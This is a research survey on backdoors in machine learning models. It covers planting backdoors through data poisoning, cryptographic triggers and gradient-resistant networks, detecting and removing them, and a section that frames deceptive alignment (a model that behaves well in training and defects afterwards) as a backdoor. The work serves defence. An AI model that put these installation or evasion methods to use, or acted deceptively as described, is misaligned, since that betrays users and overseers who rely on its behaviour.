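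The rules may also allow the attacker too much freedom, since they permit any distribution, even one that no efficient procedure could sample from. Blanc, Koch and colleagues construct a class with exponential VC dimension that an efficient algorithm can still learn if the inputs come from a distribution that can be sampled efficiently. The learning defence works separately for each distribution, so it should protect this class against any attacker limited to such distributions, although the class's VC dimension gives a much more pessimistic upper limit.

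### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

Christiano and colleagues designed the game partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training because it recognises that it is being trained, and behaves differently once it sees signs that training is over. In the analogy, ordinary training takes the place of the attacker, f is a system that always cooperates, f* is the deceptive one, D is the training distribution and x* is an input from which the system can tell that it is no longer in training.

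The statistical theorem seems encouraging at first. If ε were large compared with 1/d, deceptive behaviour would appear often enough in training for training to remove it, assuming that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In the remaining cases, where ε is small, a defender with unlimited computing power wins the game.

The Alignment Research Center doubts that this defence would work against a deceptive AI system. The voting method succeeds because a fresh sample will probably miss a random trigger, whereas a deceptive system would reason carefully about when to defect. New models trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. A defence that recognises the mechanism a system uses to conclude that it is in training would not have this problem, but the depth check for decision trees is one of very few known mechanistic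 defences.

The obfuscation theorem has an informal counterpart in ordinary trained networks. Training is unlikely to produce a punctured pseudorandom function, but people understand so little of how trained networks work that the networks are, in effect, obfuscated. In the theorem, a defender who knew the original key K could recognise the trigger at once by computing the correct output and comparing it with the model's. Developers can observe the whole training process, which might similarly give them the information they need to recognise a trigger. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes versions of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, the attacker has limited computing power, or the attacker may choose any trigger that passes a computationally demanding test.

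The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on mechanistic methods. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, "mechanistic" does not yet have a clear definition, but the working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Finding a trigger can be infeasible, as with the signature backdoor, but *Low probability estimation* suggests that estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs may be easier than finding the input that causes it.

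Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give a method for making such estimates without running the network on random inputs. It calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, tracking averages, variances and higher-order statistics called cumulants. They prove that, for wide networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, it reaches a small target error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. These networks had random weights, so the method has yet to handle the structure that training or an attacker would add.

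Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that its plan requires explanations of a network's behaviour to be not much harder to find than the behaviour itself. He thinks the chance of this is less than 50 per cent, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

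## Backdoors planted only through poisoned training data

In all these constructions, the attacker delivers the finished model or controls its random numbers. In data poisoning, the bank instead trains its own classifier on past applications from a data broker, who has slipped in some that carry a trigger and the label "approve". If the rule that separates triggers from other inputs affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the same cryptography cannot protect that rule, even when the broker holds a secret key. Kaneko proved this in October 2026.

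### Installing a rule means learning it

Let V be the rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants a model that gives a chosen output on triggers and behaves normally on everything else. An efficient test B checks whether the backdoor fires on a given input. Installation succeeds with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if the backdoor fails to fire on at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. The second rate matters because a model that gives the chosen output on every input has not implemented the rule.

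Kaneko calls an installation poisoning-based if it meets two conditions.

- The training procedure receives polynomially many examples (x, V(x)), whose inputs are independent draws from a distribution D. The error rates refer to the same distribution.
- Nothing else in the procedure depends on V, including the architecture, the initial weights and the random choices.

The attacker may choose D based on V, for instance so that half of all inputs contain a trigger, and may even run the training.

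The main lemma takes one step. Let S be the labelled sample and Train(S) the resulting model, and define

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x).

To compute h_S, one trains the model on S, runs it on x and checks whether the backdoor fires. This is an efficient procedure that turns labelled examples into predictions of V, so it is a learner for V. Its error rate is at most

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

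If half of all inputs are triggers and the backdoor fails to fire on 10 per cent of them but fires on 4 per cent of the others, h_S is wrong on 7 per cent of inputs.

If poisoning can install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the procedure and obtain an equally accurate copy. An efficient poisoning procedure therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. For example, the broker could label examples with a pseudorandom function, but the bank's model would then do no better than chance on new applications.

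Neither half needs a hardness assumption, and hiding a key does not help the attacker. A defender who sees the inputs can see any key that arrives with them, and a key can get into the weights only through the labels.

The theorem does not rule out the asymmetry of the signature backdoor, whose triggers others can recognise but not make. In some signature schemes, including ECDSA, which Bitcoin uses, anyone can narrow the public key down to a few candidates from one signed message. An efficient training procedure could do this with poisoned examples and build the signature checker into the model. A defender could reconstruct the checker in the same way, but not the signing key. Ordinary gradient-based training would be unlikely to discover such a rule, but the definition allows any efficient training procedure.

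### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to respond to triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. The defender received the same number of labelled examples and trained the same base model to detect triggers.

In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. An input was a trigger if their weighted sum, using secret weights, was at least 512 modulo 1,024. For the learnable rule, the sum depended only on the number in one secret position. For the hard rule, all 16 weights were random. Learning such a rule is a version of the Learning With Rounding problem, a relative of Learning With Errors. Sixteen weights are too few for the cryptographic argument to apply, so the experiment tests only whether gradient-based training fails, which theory also predicts.

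The table gives accuracy in per cent with 10,000 training triggers. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 |

The attackers' models scored 82 to 87 per cent on their own training examples for the hard rule, so they had memorised many of the labels without finding the rule. For the learnable rule, attackers and defenders improved together, and with 1,000 triggers the attackers scored 68 to 83 per cent and the defenders 67 to 79.

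A defender who knows the form of the rule can do much better than imitate the attacker. A wrong position matches each label with probability one half, so checking all 16 positions against 11 random examples identifies the right one with more than 99 per cent probability.

In the second experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000, and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5 per cent. For every k, the attacker's median sample size was equal to the defender's or one step smaller.

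The third experiment used published attacks designed to evade particular detectors, but their rules were no harder to reconstruct. The attacker scored 86 per cent and the defender 84 when the trigger was sentence structure (Hidden Killer), 79 and 80 when it was writing style (StyleBkd), and 90 and 88 when it was a statistical pattern of words (BITE).

### Where the labelled triggers come from

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples from the attacker's distribution. Anyone who has them already knows that there is a backdoor, so the theorem doesn't help detect one. Kaneko treats obtaining representative triggers as a separate question, and acknowledges that an attacker can make this difficult by using rare or obscure triggers.

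A fraud investigation might supply some inputs that trigger the backdoor. Another source is trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that make the model produce a suspicious output. The search can follow gradients for images, but not directly for text, which consists of discrete tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The search also has to exclude words that naturally lead to the suspicious output, as *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out.

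Kaneko tried an inversion method called Piccolo on the rules with k secret strings. The defender used Piccolo's candidates to propose inputs, then labelled each one by whether the model gave the hostile sentence. For k up to 2, this worked as well as true labels. For k from 3 to 8, it needed about one step more data. At k = 9 some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and at k = 10 most did. The defender knew the hostile sentence in advance, but the bank would not.

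*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner that needs neither the trigger nor the target output. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. A poisoned model often reproduces these examples in full when given only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. The scanner samples 510 outputs, collects recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. An approximate trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time.

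Memorisation does not guarantee detection, however. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers and may miss ones that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The methods in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, which look for triggers defined by meaning, worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

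The attacker may need very few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

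By the lemma, a defender would also need at most 250 triggers, along with ordinary text. Repeating the attacker's procedure would take polynomial time, but it would mean training a model on up to 260 billion tokens, which few defenders could afford. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a learner that uses much less compute would be enough.

### What poisoning leaves out

The theorem does not cover attackers who tamper with the training randomness, write the weights directly or choose the backdoored function themselves. Nor does it cover models that consult an outside service to recognise triggers. Kaneko observes that every known cryptographic backdoor relies on an attacker or model of this kind.

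A data broker has none of these powers, but could optimise the training inputs against the secret key. The theorem does not cover this case either, because such inputs would follow a different distribution from the triggers used later. A defender who sees only the later triggers might lack information that was available during training. No known poisoning attack achieves cryptographic hardness in this way, but the theorem does not rule one out.

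The bank has one advantage over a buyer of finished models because the poisoned examples are in its own training set, though it doesn't know which ones they are.

### When a model has room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when poisoning can succeed. They consider two-class problems and assume that some available classifier is always right, that a trigger never changes an input's true label, and that the learner picks a classifier that fits its training data perfectly. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while staying correct on real data. A backdoor attack exists exactly when this capacity is at least one, counting only sets of inputs that permitted triggers can produce.

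Suppose a linear classifier reads 100 numbers, but real data vary in only 60 independent directions. The classifier's capacity is then at least 40, and an attacker can use a shift in an unused direction as a trigger. If real data instead fill a convex region and triggered inputs must stay inside it, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has capacity zero, so no attack works.

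The number of poisoned examples that suffices in this theorem does not depend on the amount of clean data, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' findings. But this number grows with the VC dimension, so the theorem does not explain why 250 documents were enough for models of such different sizes. A newer analysis, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), calculates how the trigger affects clean accuracy and attack success for regularised linear models, assuming each class of data has a Gaussian distribution.

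Manoj and Blum also study defence, assuming that the learner knows which triggers are permitted and can minimise the training error under the worst of them. If this worst-case error has a finite VC dimension and there is enough data, the learner can either find a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the training set as corrupted. Under similar conditions, and with a limited share of poisoned data, filtering out enough poisoned examples is equivalent to learning a resistant classifier. The equivalence holds for efficient algorithms only if the minimisation is efficient, and Manoj and Blum warn that the minimisation may be intractable.

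### Looking for outliers

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a practical way to filter training data by looking for spectral signatures. The defender trains a network and records its internal representation of every example with a given label. The defender then finds the direction in which these representations vary most, discards the examples farthest from the average along that direction, and retrains the network. The procedure takes polynomial time.

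The method is guaranteed to work if the averages of the poisoned and clean groups are far enough apart. When poisoned examples make up a fraction ε of those with the label, and each group has a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the guarantee requires the averages to differ by at least σ√(6/ε). This is about 11σ when 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned. Raw images do not separate this well, but training tends to amplify the trigger because the trigger reliably predicts the label. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify about 90 per cent of triggered test images. After filtering and retraining, the error rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

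An attacker can try to prevent the separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images whose representations were close to those of the target class. Each test set had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method should have flagged 135 images each time, but for most pairs of classes it caught no poisoned ones.

### Is the trigger just another feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether poisoned examples are outliers. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, and the resulting models tended to classify other images as cats when a hat was added. Yet a cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger on ImageNet without any poisoning. They conclude that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about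 the data or the attack. The examples support this conclusion well, but they are not an impossibility theorem.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that has it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that have it. The trigger's strength must exceed that of every equally common feature by some δ. A second assumption is that a linear formula predicts the model's outputs from the list of examples included in training, with a mean squared error of at most ε. (Here ε measures the formula's error.) With n training examples, p of them poisoned, and a constant C, the poisoned examples are the unique solution of an optimisation problem if

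δ > 2pC · √ε · n^(1/4).

This condition is demanding, since for 750 poisoned images among 50,000, δ must exceed about 22,000·C·√ε. Khaddaj and colleagues tested their assumptions by measuring correlations. The correlations support the method but do not establish that this inequality holds.

The task is to choose p examples so that the matrix entries linking them have the largest possible sum. This is NP-hard in general, so they used a greedy search instead. On eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, the search identified enough poisoned images that networks retrained without them classified 83 to 85 per cent of triggered images correctly, compared with 11 to 76 per cent without a defence and 13 to 86 per cent with spectral signatures. The search succeeded despite the problem's worst-case hardness, but estimating the matrix required training 100,000 networks for each attack.

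### Detection as a hypothesis test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves an impossibility theorem about detecting poisoned training data. Honest training examples come from a distribution P₀, and an attacker may replace some of them with draws from another distribution P_b. The detector must determine whether this has happened. It has unlimited computing power and is given all the training data and the exact P₀, but not P_b. A detector given only the trained model can do no better.

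The theorem concerns universal detectors, which must work for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. If there are infinitely many possible examples and β is above zero, every detector does no better than guessing against some pair. With K possible examples, an error probability of at most α requires roughly

N ≥ √(βK · ln(1/(2α)))

training examples.

The proof works like the birthday problem. Let P₀ be uniform over all K examples. The attacker secretly picks a random subset of βK examples and draws poisoned examples only from that subset. The two distributions are very far apart, but the attacker's sample looks uniform until an example repeats, which takes about √(βK) draws. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound for CIFAR-10-sized images is 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples.

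In this proof, the label is part of the example and is uniformly random, so a classifier has nothing to learn, and the "poisoned" data need not give anyone control over the model. Pichler and colleagues also construct a small example in which poisoning does change a classifier's decisions, but the detector in that example examines the data in only one direction, which the attacker knows. They conclude that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attacker, but they do not claim that detection is impossible in specific settings.

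They also show that if recognising data from outside P₀ is PAC learnable for the permitted pairs of distributions, a detector with the training data and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one given both P₀ and P_b. In Kaneko's theorem, the labelled triggers provide direct information about P_b, so reconstruction can succeed where universal detection fails.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and Gallagher (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, consider only attacks that achieve their intended effect. They argue that such an attack must create a dependence between the poisoned and clean data, and give a statistical test that is mathematically guaranteed to identify it. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, whose proof allows poisoned data that have no useful effect on the model.

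## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A bank with enough clean data and computing power does not need to know whether the classifier it bought contains a backdoor, because it can discard the classifier and train its own. Removing a backdoor is therefore worthwhile only if the bank can use the untrusted classifier to produce a safe one with less data or computation than training from scratch would take.

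Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that, for some tasks, a backdoor can be removed without being detected. Their methods only query the model and never look for a backdoor. They rely on structure in the true labels, which the company does not control.

### What counts as removal

Many functions classify loan applications accurately, and a dishonest company delivers one that suits its purposes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat any such choice as a backdoor, so removing the backdoor requires undoing that choice.

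For each distribution D of labelled examples, the definition fixes an ideal distribution of clean models, which may depend on D but not on the delivered model. It could be the distribution of models that the bank would get by training honestly. A removal method can query the delivered model and draw examples from D. The method is secure if, for every delivered model with a low enough error rate, its output is accurate and has almost the ideal distribution. The bank may still get wrong answers on some applications, as with any trained model, but the company has almost no influence over which ones.

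The bank can check the delivered model's error rate on clean examples without trusting the company, but it generally has to assume that the true labels have the required structure.

A global method returns a complete clean model, while a local method returns only the answer for one input x\*, which can take much less computation. The company may choose x\* after building the model. Local mitigation can therefore handle a trigger such as altered digits in a loan amount, unlike the run-time defences of Christiano and colleagues, which require a random trigger.

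### Asking about random inputs

Suppose every input is a list of whole numbers modulo a prime p, all lists are equally likely, and the true label is a weighted sum of the numbers modulo p. Let f be the delivered model. To find the label of x, the bank draws a random list r and computes

f(x + r) − f(r) (mod p).

If the model answers both queries correctly, subtracting its answer for r from its answer for x + r gives the label of x, because the weighted sum for x + r is the sum for x plus the sum for r. For example, with p = 11 and weights 3 and 5, the input x = (2, 4) has label 4. If r = (7, 1), the correct answers are 8 for x + r = (9, 5) and 4 for r, and 8 − 4 = 4.

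Suppose the model errs on 1 per cent of all inputs, triggers included. Whatever x is, r and x + r are each uniformly random, so the model's answer on each is wrong with probability 1 per cent, and the difference between the two answers is wrong with probability at most 2 per cent. The bank repeats the calculation with fresh values of r and takes a majority vote. With 7 votes, the majority is wrong with probability at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and with 25 votes, at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

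A trigger has no effect here because the bank almost never submits it to the model. If x contains a valid signature, for instance, adding r scrambles it. The company chooses which inputs the model gets wrong, but a random query has only a 1 per cent chance of hitting one of them, whichever it chooses.

The bank must draw r itself after delivery, since a company that could predict r could make the model err on x + r. The bank must also run the model on its own machines. If the company answered the queries, it could notice that two of them differ by exactly x.

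Computer scientists call such problems randomly self-reducible, and since the 1980s they have used this property to correct faulty programs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a program that adds numbers modulo n but errs on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, one draws a random u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. The probability that at least one of the three calls errs is at most 45 per cent, so the majority answer over many repetitions is almost certainly right.

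*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, explains how this extends to polynomials modulo a prime. Along any straight line through x, a polynomial of degree d in n variables becomes a polynomial of degree d in one variable. The bank picks a random line, queries the model at d + 1 other points on it and interpolates to find the value at x. Each point is uniformly random on its own, so if the model errs on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all d + 1 answers are correct with probability at least two thirds. For 100 variables and degree 3, the polynomial can have 176,851 coefficients, but each vote takes four queries.

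### Inputs that are real numbers

Loan amounts do not wrap around as integers modulo a prime do. If inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region of n-dimensional space, x + r may fall outside the region, where the model's accuracy on D does not guarantee a correct answer. Even if x + r stays inside, its distribution depends on x, which the company may have chosen. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore use a different pair of queries.

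1. Draw a point uniformly from the region and follow the line from x\* through that point to the boundary. Let t be the length of this line.
2. Choose another point on the line, at distance r from x\*, with probability density n·rⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ.
3. Query the model at both points and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x\*.
4. Repeat with new points, ignore pairs that lie too close together, and take the median of the results.

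The density in the second step makes the second point uniform over the region too. Choosing it evenly along the line would put too many points near x\*. In a 100-dimensional ball around x\*, for example, half the points would fall within half the radius, which contains only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ fraction of the volume.

For the same reason, the two points usually lie close together near the far end of the line, so extending the line back to x\* magnifies any error. In 100 dimensions, their distances from x\* are typically 98.6 and 99.7 per cent of t. If each answer is off by up to 0.01, the result at x\* can be off by 1.8.

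The theorem therefore requires the model to be about 20n times as accurate as the final answer. Suppose a bank uses n = 100 measurements to predict its loss on a loan, and wants answers within £100. On at least 99 per cent of inputs, the model must then be within 5 pence of the true label, and the true labels must be equally close to a linear function. Under these conditions, the method gives an answer within £100, except with negligible probability. It uses a number of queries that is proportional to the security parameter s and does not depend on n, and it requires no clean examples.

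The company can still choose the answer within that margin of £100. The bank can reduce this influence by adding a random offset and rounding to a coarse grid. With a grid spacing of £10,000, the company's choice changes the rounded answer with probability at most about 1 per cent, but the answer is much less precise.

A second method does better if the noise in the true labels is independent and not malicious. It compares the model's answers with clean labels to estimate the bias that the company could have introduced, then subtracts that bias. The average answer is then exactly right for every x\*, and errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n.

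For polynomials of degree d, the corresponding factor is about (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants. With n = 100 and d = 3, the factor is about 700 million, so the model would have to be almost perfect. This problem does not arise over a finite field, where each answer is either right or wrong.

### Recovering a whole model

The global method uses a different kind of structure. Suppose each input is a list of n yes-or-no answers, written as +1 and −1, and all lists are equally likely. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of the entries in some set of positions. The weights are the function's Fourier coefficients. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a function τ-heavy if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in absolute value.

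Suppose borrowers repay exactly when at least two of three particular answers are favourable. This rule equals

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃),

so it has four coefficients of size 0.5 and all the others are zero. A classifier that disagrees with the rule on 1 per cent of inputs has coefficients within 0.02 of these. Whatever backdoor it contains, the same four coefficients are at least 0.48 in size and the rest are at most 0.02.

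The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds all the large coefficients of a function with polynomially many queries, although there are 2ⁿ coefficients. The bank uses it to list the relevant parities, then re-estimates their weights from its own clean examples. The list is the same for every sufficiently accurate model, so the company has almost no influence over the result. The theorem also allows for noisy labels, and its general proof requires a lower error rate, at most (τ/12)², which is 0.17 per cent in this example.

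For some rules, this method is much faster than any known way of learning them. If the label depends on only log₂ n of the n answers, all nonzero coefficients are at least 2/n in size, so the method takes polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such rules from random examples alone.

However, with 1,024 questions, ten of which matter, the delivered model must err on no more than one input in 38 million. The bank would need more than 100 million clean examples just to confirm that accuracy, far more than it would need in principle to determine the rule. In this case, the model reduces the computation the bank needs but not the data.

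| True labels close to | Output | Clean examples | Queries to the model | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A τ-heavy function | Whole model | Polynomial in 1/τ and s | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | No polynomial-time method known for some of these functions |
| A linear function of n real numbers | One answer | None | Proportional to s | At least proportional to n examples |
| A polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | One answer | None | Proportional to d·s | At least n^(c·d) examples, for some constant c > 0 |

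Real loan applications are not uniformly distributed, and ordinary regression can learn a linear rule with 100 coefficients from a modest number of examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. Alam and Saalmann list as open questions what structure mitigation needs and whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

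### Limits on what the suspect model can contribute

The restriction to particular input distributions is partly unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply a 2009 theorem of Feldman about agnostic learning, in which the labels need not exactly follow any rule in the class. By this theorem, if a method can learn under every input distribution by querying the labelling function, a learner can also succeed without queries. The learner draws a large random sample, treats it as the entire population and uses it to answer the method's queries. This works because the method must also succeed on the sample's distribution.

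The sample must contain about (d log(d/ε))/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension and ε the permitted excess error, and the running time hardly changes. A method that only queries the model and must work for every distribution therefore cannot learn with much less data or computation, even if the model has no backdoor.

The labels must also have structure. Suppose each n-bit input has an independent random label. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues sketch a proof that a global method with k clean examples and q queries can do no better than a learner with about 2(k + q) clean examples. The method can only store the labels it has seen and guess the rest.

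Their argument uses only the requirement that the output be accurate, which a defender who can read the weights could meet by copying the model, backdoor included. The security requirement rules that out. Suppose the company delivers either an accurate model or the same model with its answer on x\* reversed. Both have nearly the same error rate, so a secure method must give almost the same answer on x\* in both cases. It therefore cannot use the model's answer on x\*, and if the labels have no structure, nothing else in the model helps determine the correct answer, so the method needs a clean example of x\* itself. A secure and accurate method thus needs clean examples of most inputs, even if it can read every weight.

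For labels that an efficient program can compute, the obfuscation theorem of Christiano and colleagues gives a conditional limit on removal. A defender who could recover the original function's output on x\* could recognise the trigger by comparing that output with the model's, and the theorem rules out such recognition for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. But the proof uses an original function that no efficient algorithm can learn.

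**Nobody has proved a general lower bound for removal.** Such a bound would also be a lower bound for learning, because a defender can always discard the model and train a new one. If an efficient algorithm can learn the task and the defender has clean examples, the defender can remove the backdoor in polynomial time. It is an open question how much less computation removal can take than training, especially when the defender can read the weights. Repair is hard as a worst-case decision problem, but that result does not settle the question because it applies to specially built networks and restricts which weights may change.

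### Mitigation compared with detection

A bank with a reliable local method for a classification task can also flag suspicious applications as they arrive by comparing the method's answer with the model's. It still may not be able to tell whether the model has a backdoor when it is delivered, because the two answers differ only on inputs that contain a trigger and on ordinary errors.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies the relationship between detection and mitigation for adversarial inputs. In its setting, an honest trainer publishes a model and an attacker then submits inputs designed to make it fail. A detection defence must raise an alarm whenever the model's answers are wrong. A mitigation defence may replace the model's answers, and it succeeds if it answers correctly or raises an alarm.

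For classification, a defender can convert a detector into a mitigator, and vice versa. A detector becomes a mitigator if the defender returns the model's answers together with the detector's output. A mitigator becomes a detector if the defender raises an alarm whenever the mitigator's answers differ substantially from the model's. The second conversion works because each input has only one correct label.

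A generative task, such as writing text, has many acceptable outputs, so two answers can differ without either being wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task that can be defended by mitigation but not by detection. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input of level k is also an input, of level at least k + √k, rounded down. A model trained on K examples can handle levels only up to about K. An attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as inputs until they reach a level the model cannot handle.

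Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted, which hides their difficulty level. The attacker encrypts a hard input, and a detector cannot distinguish it from an easy one. A mitigator can answer without knowing the level by computing on the encrypted input with about √K fresh examples (about a thousand if K is a million, ignoring constants). Detection fails even if the detector can use any number of examples polynomial in K and the attacker can use only a constant number.

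The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data; publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true; and strongly unforgeable signatures.

The separation assumes an honest trainer, so it does not concern backdoors. Gluch and Goldwasser note that if the trainer may be malicious, it is unclear whether the two kinds of defence are equivalent, even for classification.

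### Averaging over nearby inputs

Randomised smoothing needs much weaker assumptions about the labels. The bank adds random noise to the application many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Alam and Saalmann state the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is normal with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability p. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer on every input within distance

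R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, R is 1.16 if p = 0.99 but only 0.13 if p = 0.6.

This holds for every model, so a backdoor that changes the input by less than R cannot change the smoothed answer. That answer may still be wrong. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a similar averaging method preserves accuracy if the true labels and the distribution of inputs are smooth enough, apart from an extra error that grows with σ. The bank can also measure the loss of accuracy on clean data.

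To choose σ, the bank needs an upper bound on the size of the trigger. A company that knows σ can design a larger trigger, or use an error-correcting code so that its signature survives the noise. In some cases, the noise required would make the model useless. In the random Fourier network, noise far shorter than the key averages the cosines almost to zero.

Smoothing also fails if the company corrupts the model's answers throughout a neighbourhood of one chosen application. The tax authority's secret list could work this way, with the model approving every filing that closely resembles one on the list. Inputs from such neighbourhoods can be so rare in ordinary data that the model's measured accuracy does not change, yet almost all the noisy copies fall inside them. Random self-reduction avoids this problem because it spreads its queries over the whole distribution.

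### Fine-tuning and networks that resist it

The bank might instead train the delivered network a little further on clean data, hoping to disrupt the backdoor with a fraction of the original computation. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. Any network can be converted into one that computes the same function but that gradient descent does not change. The converted network has one extra layer and is larger by only a constant factor.

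The construction makes three copies of the network and adds an output node that takes a majority vote. The node outputs 1 if v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2, where each v is the 0-or-1 output of one copy. Changing a single weight inside one copy can affect only that copy's output, so the majority stays the same. Small changes to the output node don't matter either, because the three identical copies' outputs sum to either 0 or 3, and the threshold can move anywhere between those values. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is therefore zero on every input. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss computed from the outputs is also zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

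The theorem is less discouraging for a bank that can inspect the network. The bank could notice the three copies and keep one, and it would see that training had changed nothing. The proof considers one weight at a time, so it gives no guarantee if the bank perturbs many weights at once. It also does not cover weight decay, a common addition to the loss that shrinks weights regardless of the data. Practical methods for training networks with threshold nodes also replace the true derivative with an approximation, because the true derivative is zero almost everywhere.

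Signature backdoors can persist without this construction. Clean training data contain no valid signatures, so the checker gives the same negative result on every example. If the checker ends in a ReLU or threshold node, the derivatives of the loss with respect to its internal weights are zero, so training doesn't change them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their Fourier and sparse-PCA backdoors can also be made to persist.

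Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored image classifiers on 1 per cent of the training set for 20 epochs (passes through the data). For ResNet-18 on traffic signs, the share of triggered images assigned to the target class fell from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent. The same triggers succeeded on 2.8 per cent of images in the unmodified networks, so a considerable part of the backdoor remained. On CIFAR-10, where 1 per cent of the training set is 500 images, the triggers still succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time after 20 epochs in both the convolutional network and the vision transformer.

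The backdoor plausibly persists because gradient descent changes a node's incoming weights only by multiples of the layer's inputs. If clean images hardly vary along the secret direction, the weights along it hardly change. This does not explain why the traffic-sign network behaved differently. Its success rate before fine-tuning also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 28.7 percentage points.

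### Verifying the training

A bank that buys only computing power can try to prevent a backdoor instead of removing one. The bank chooses the training algorithm and data, and the company that trains the model supplies a cryptographic proof (a zk-SNARK) that it used them to produce the delivered weights. The bank can check this proof much faster than it could repeat the training.

Such a proof does not rule out the Fourier backdoor, which requires only false random numbers, so Alam and Saalmann have an honest party provide the random numbers. The company should also have to commit to the data and all other settings before it sees those numbers. Otherwise, it could try many settings and keep the most useful result.

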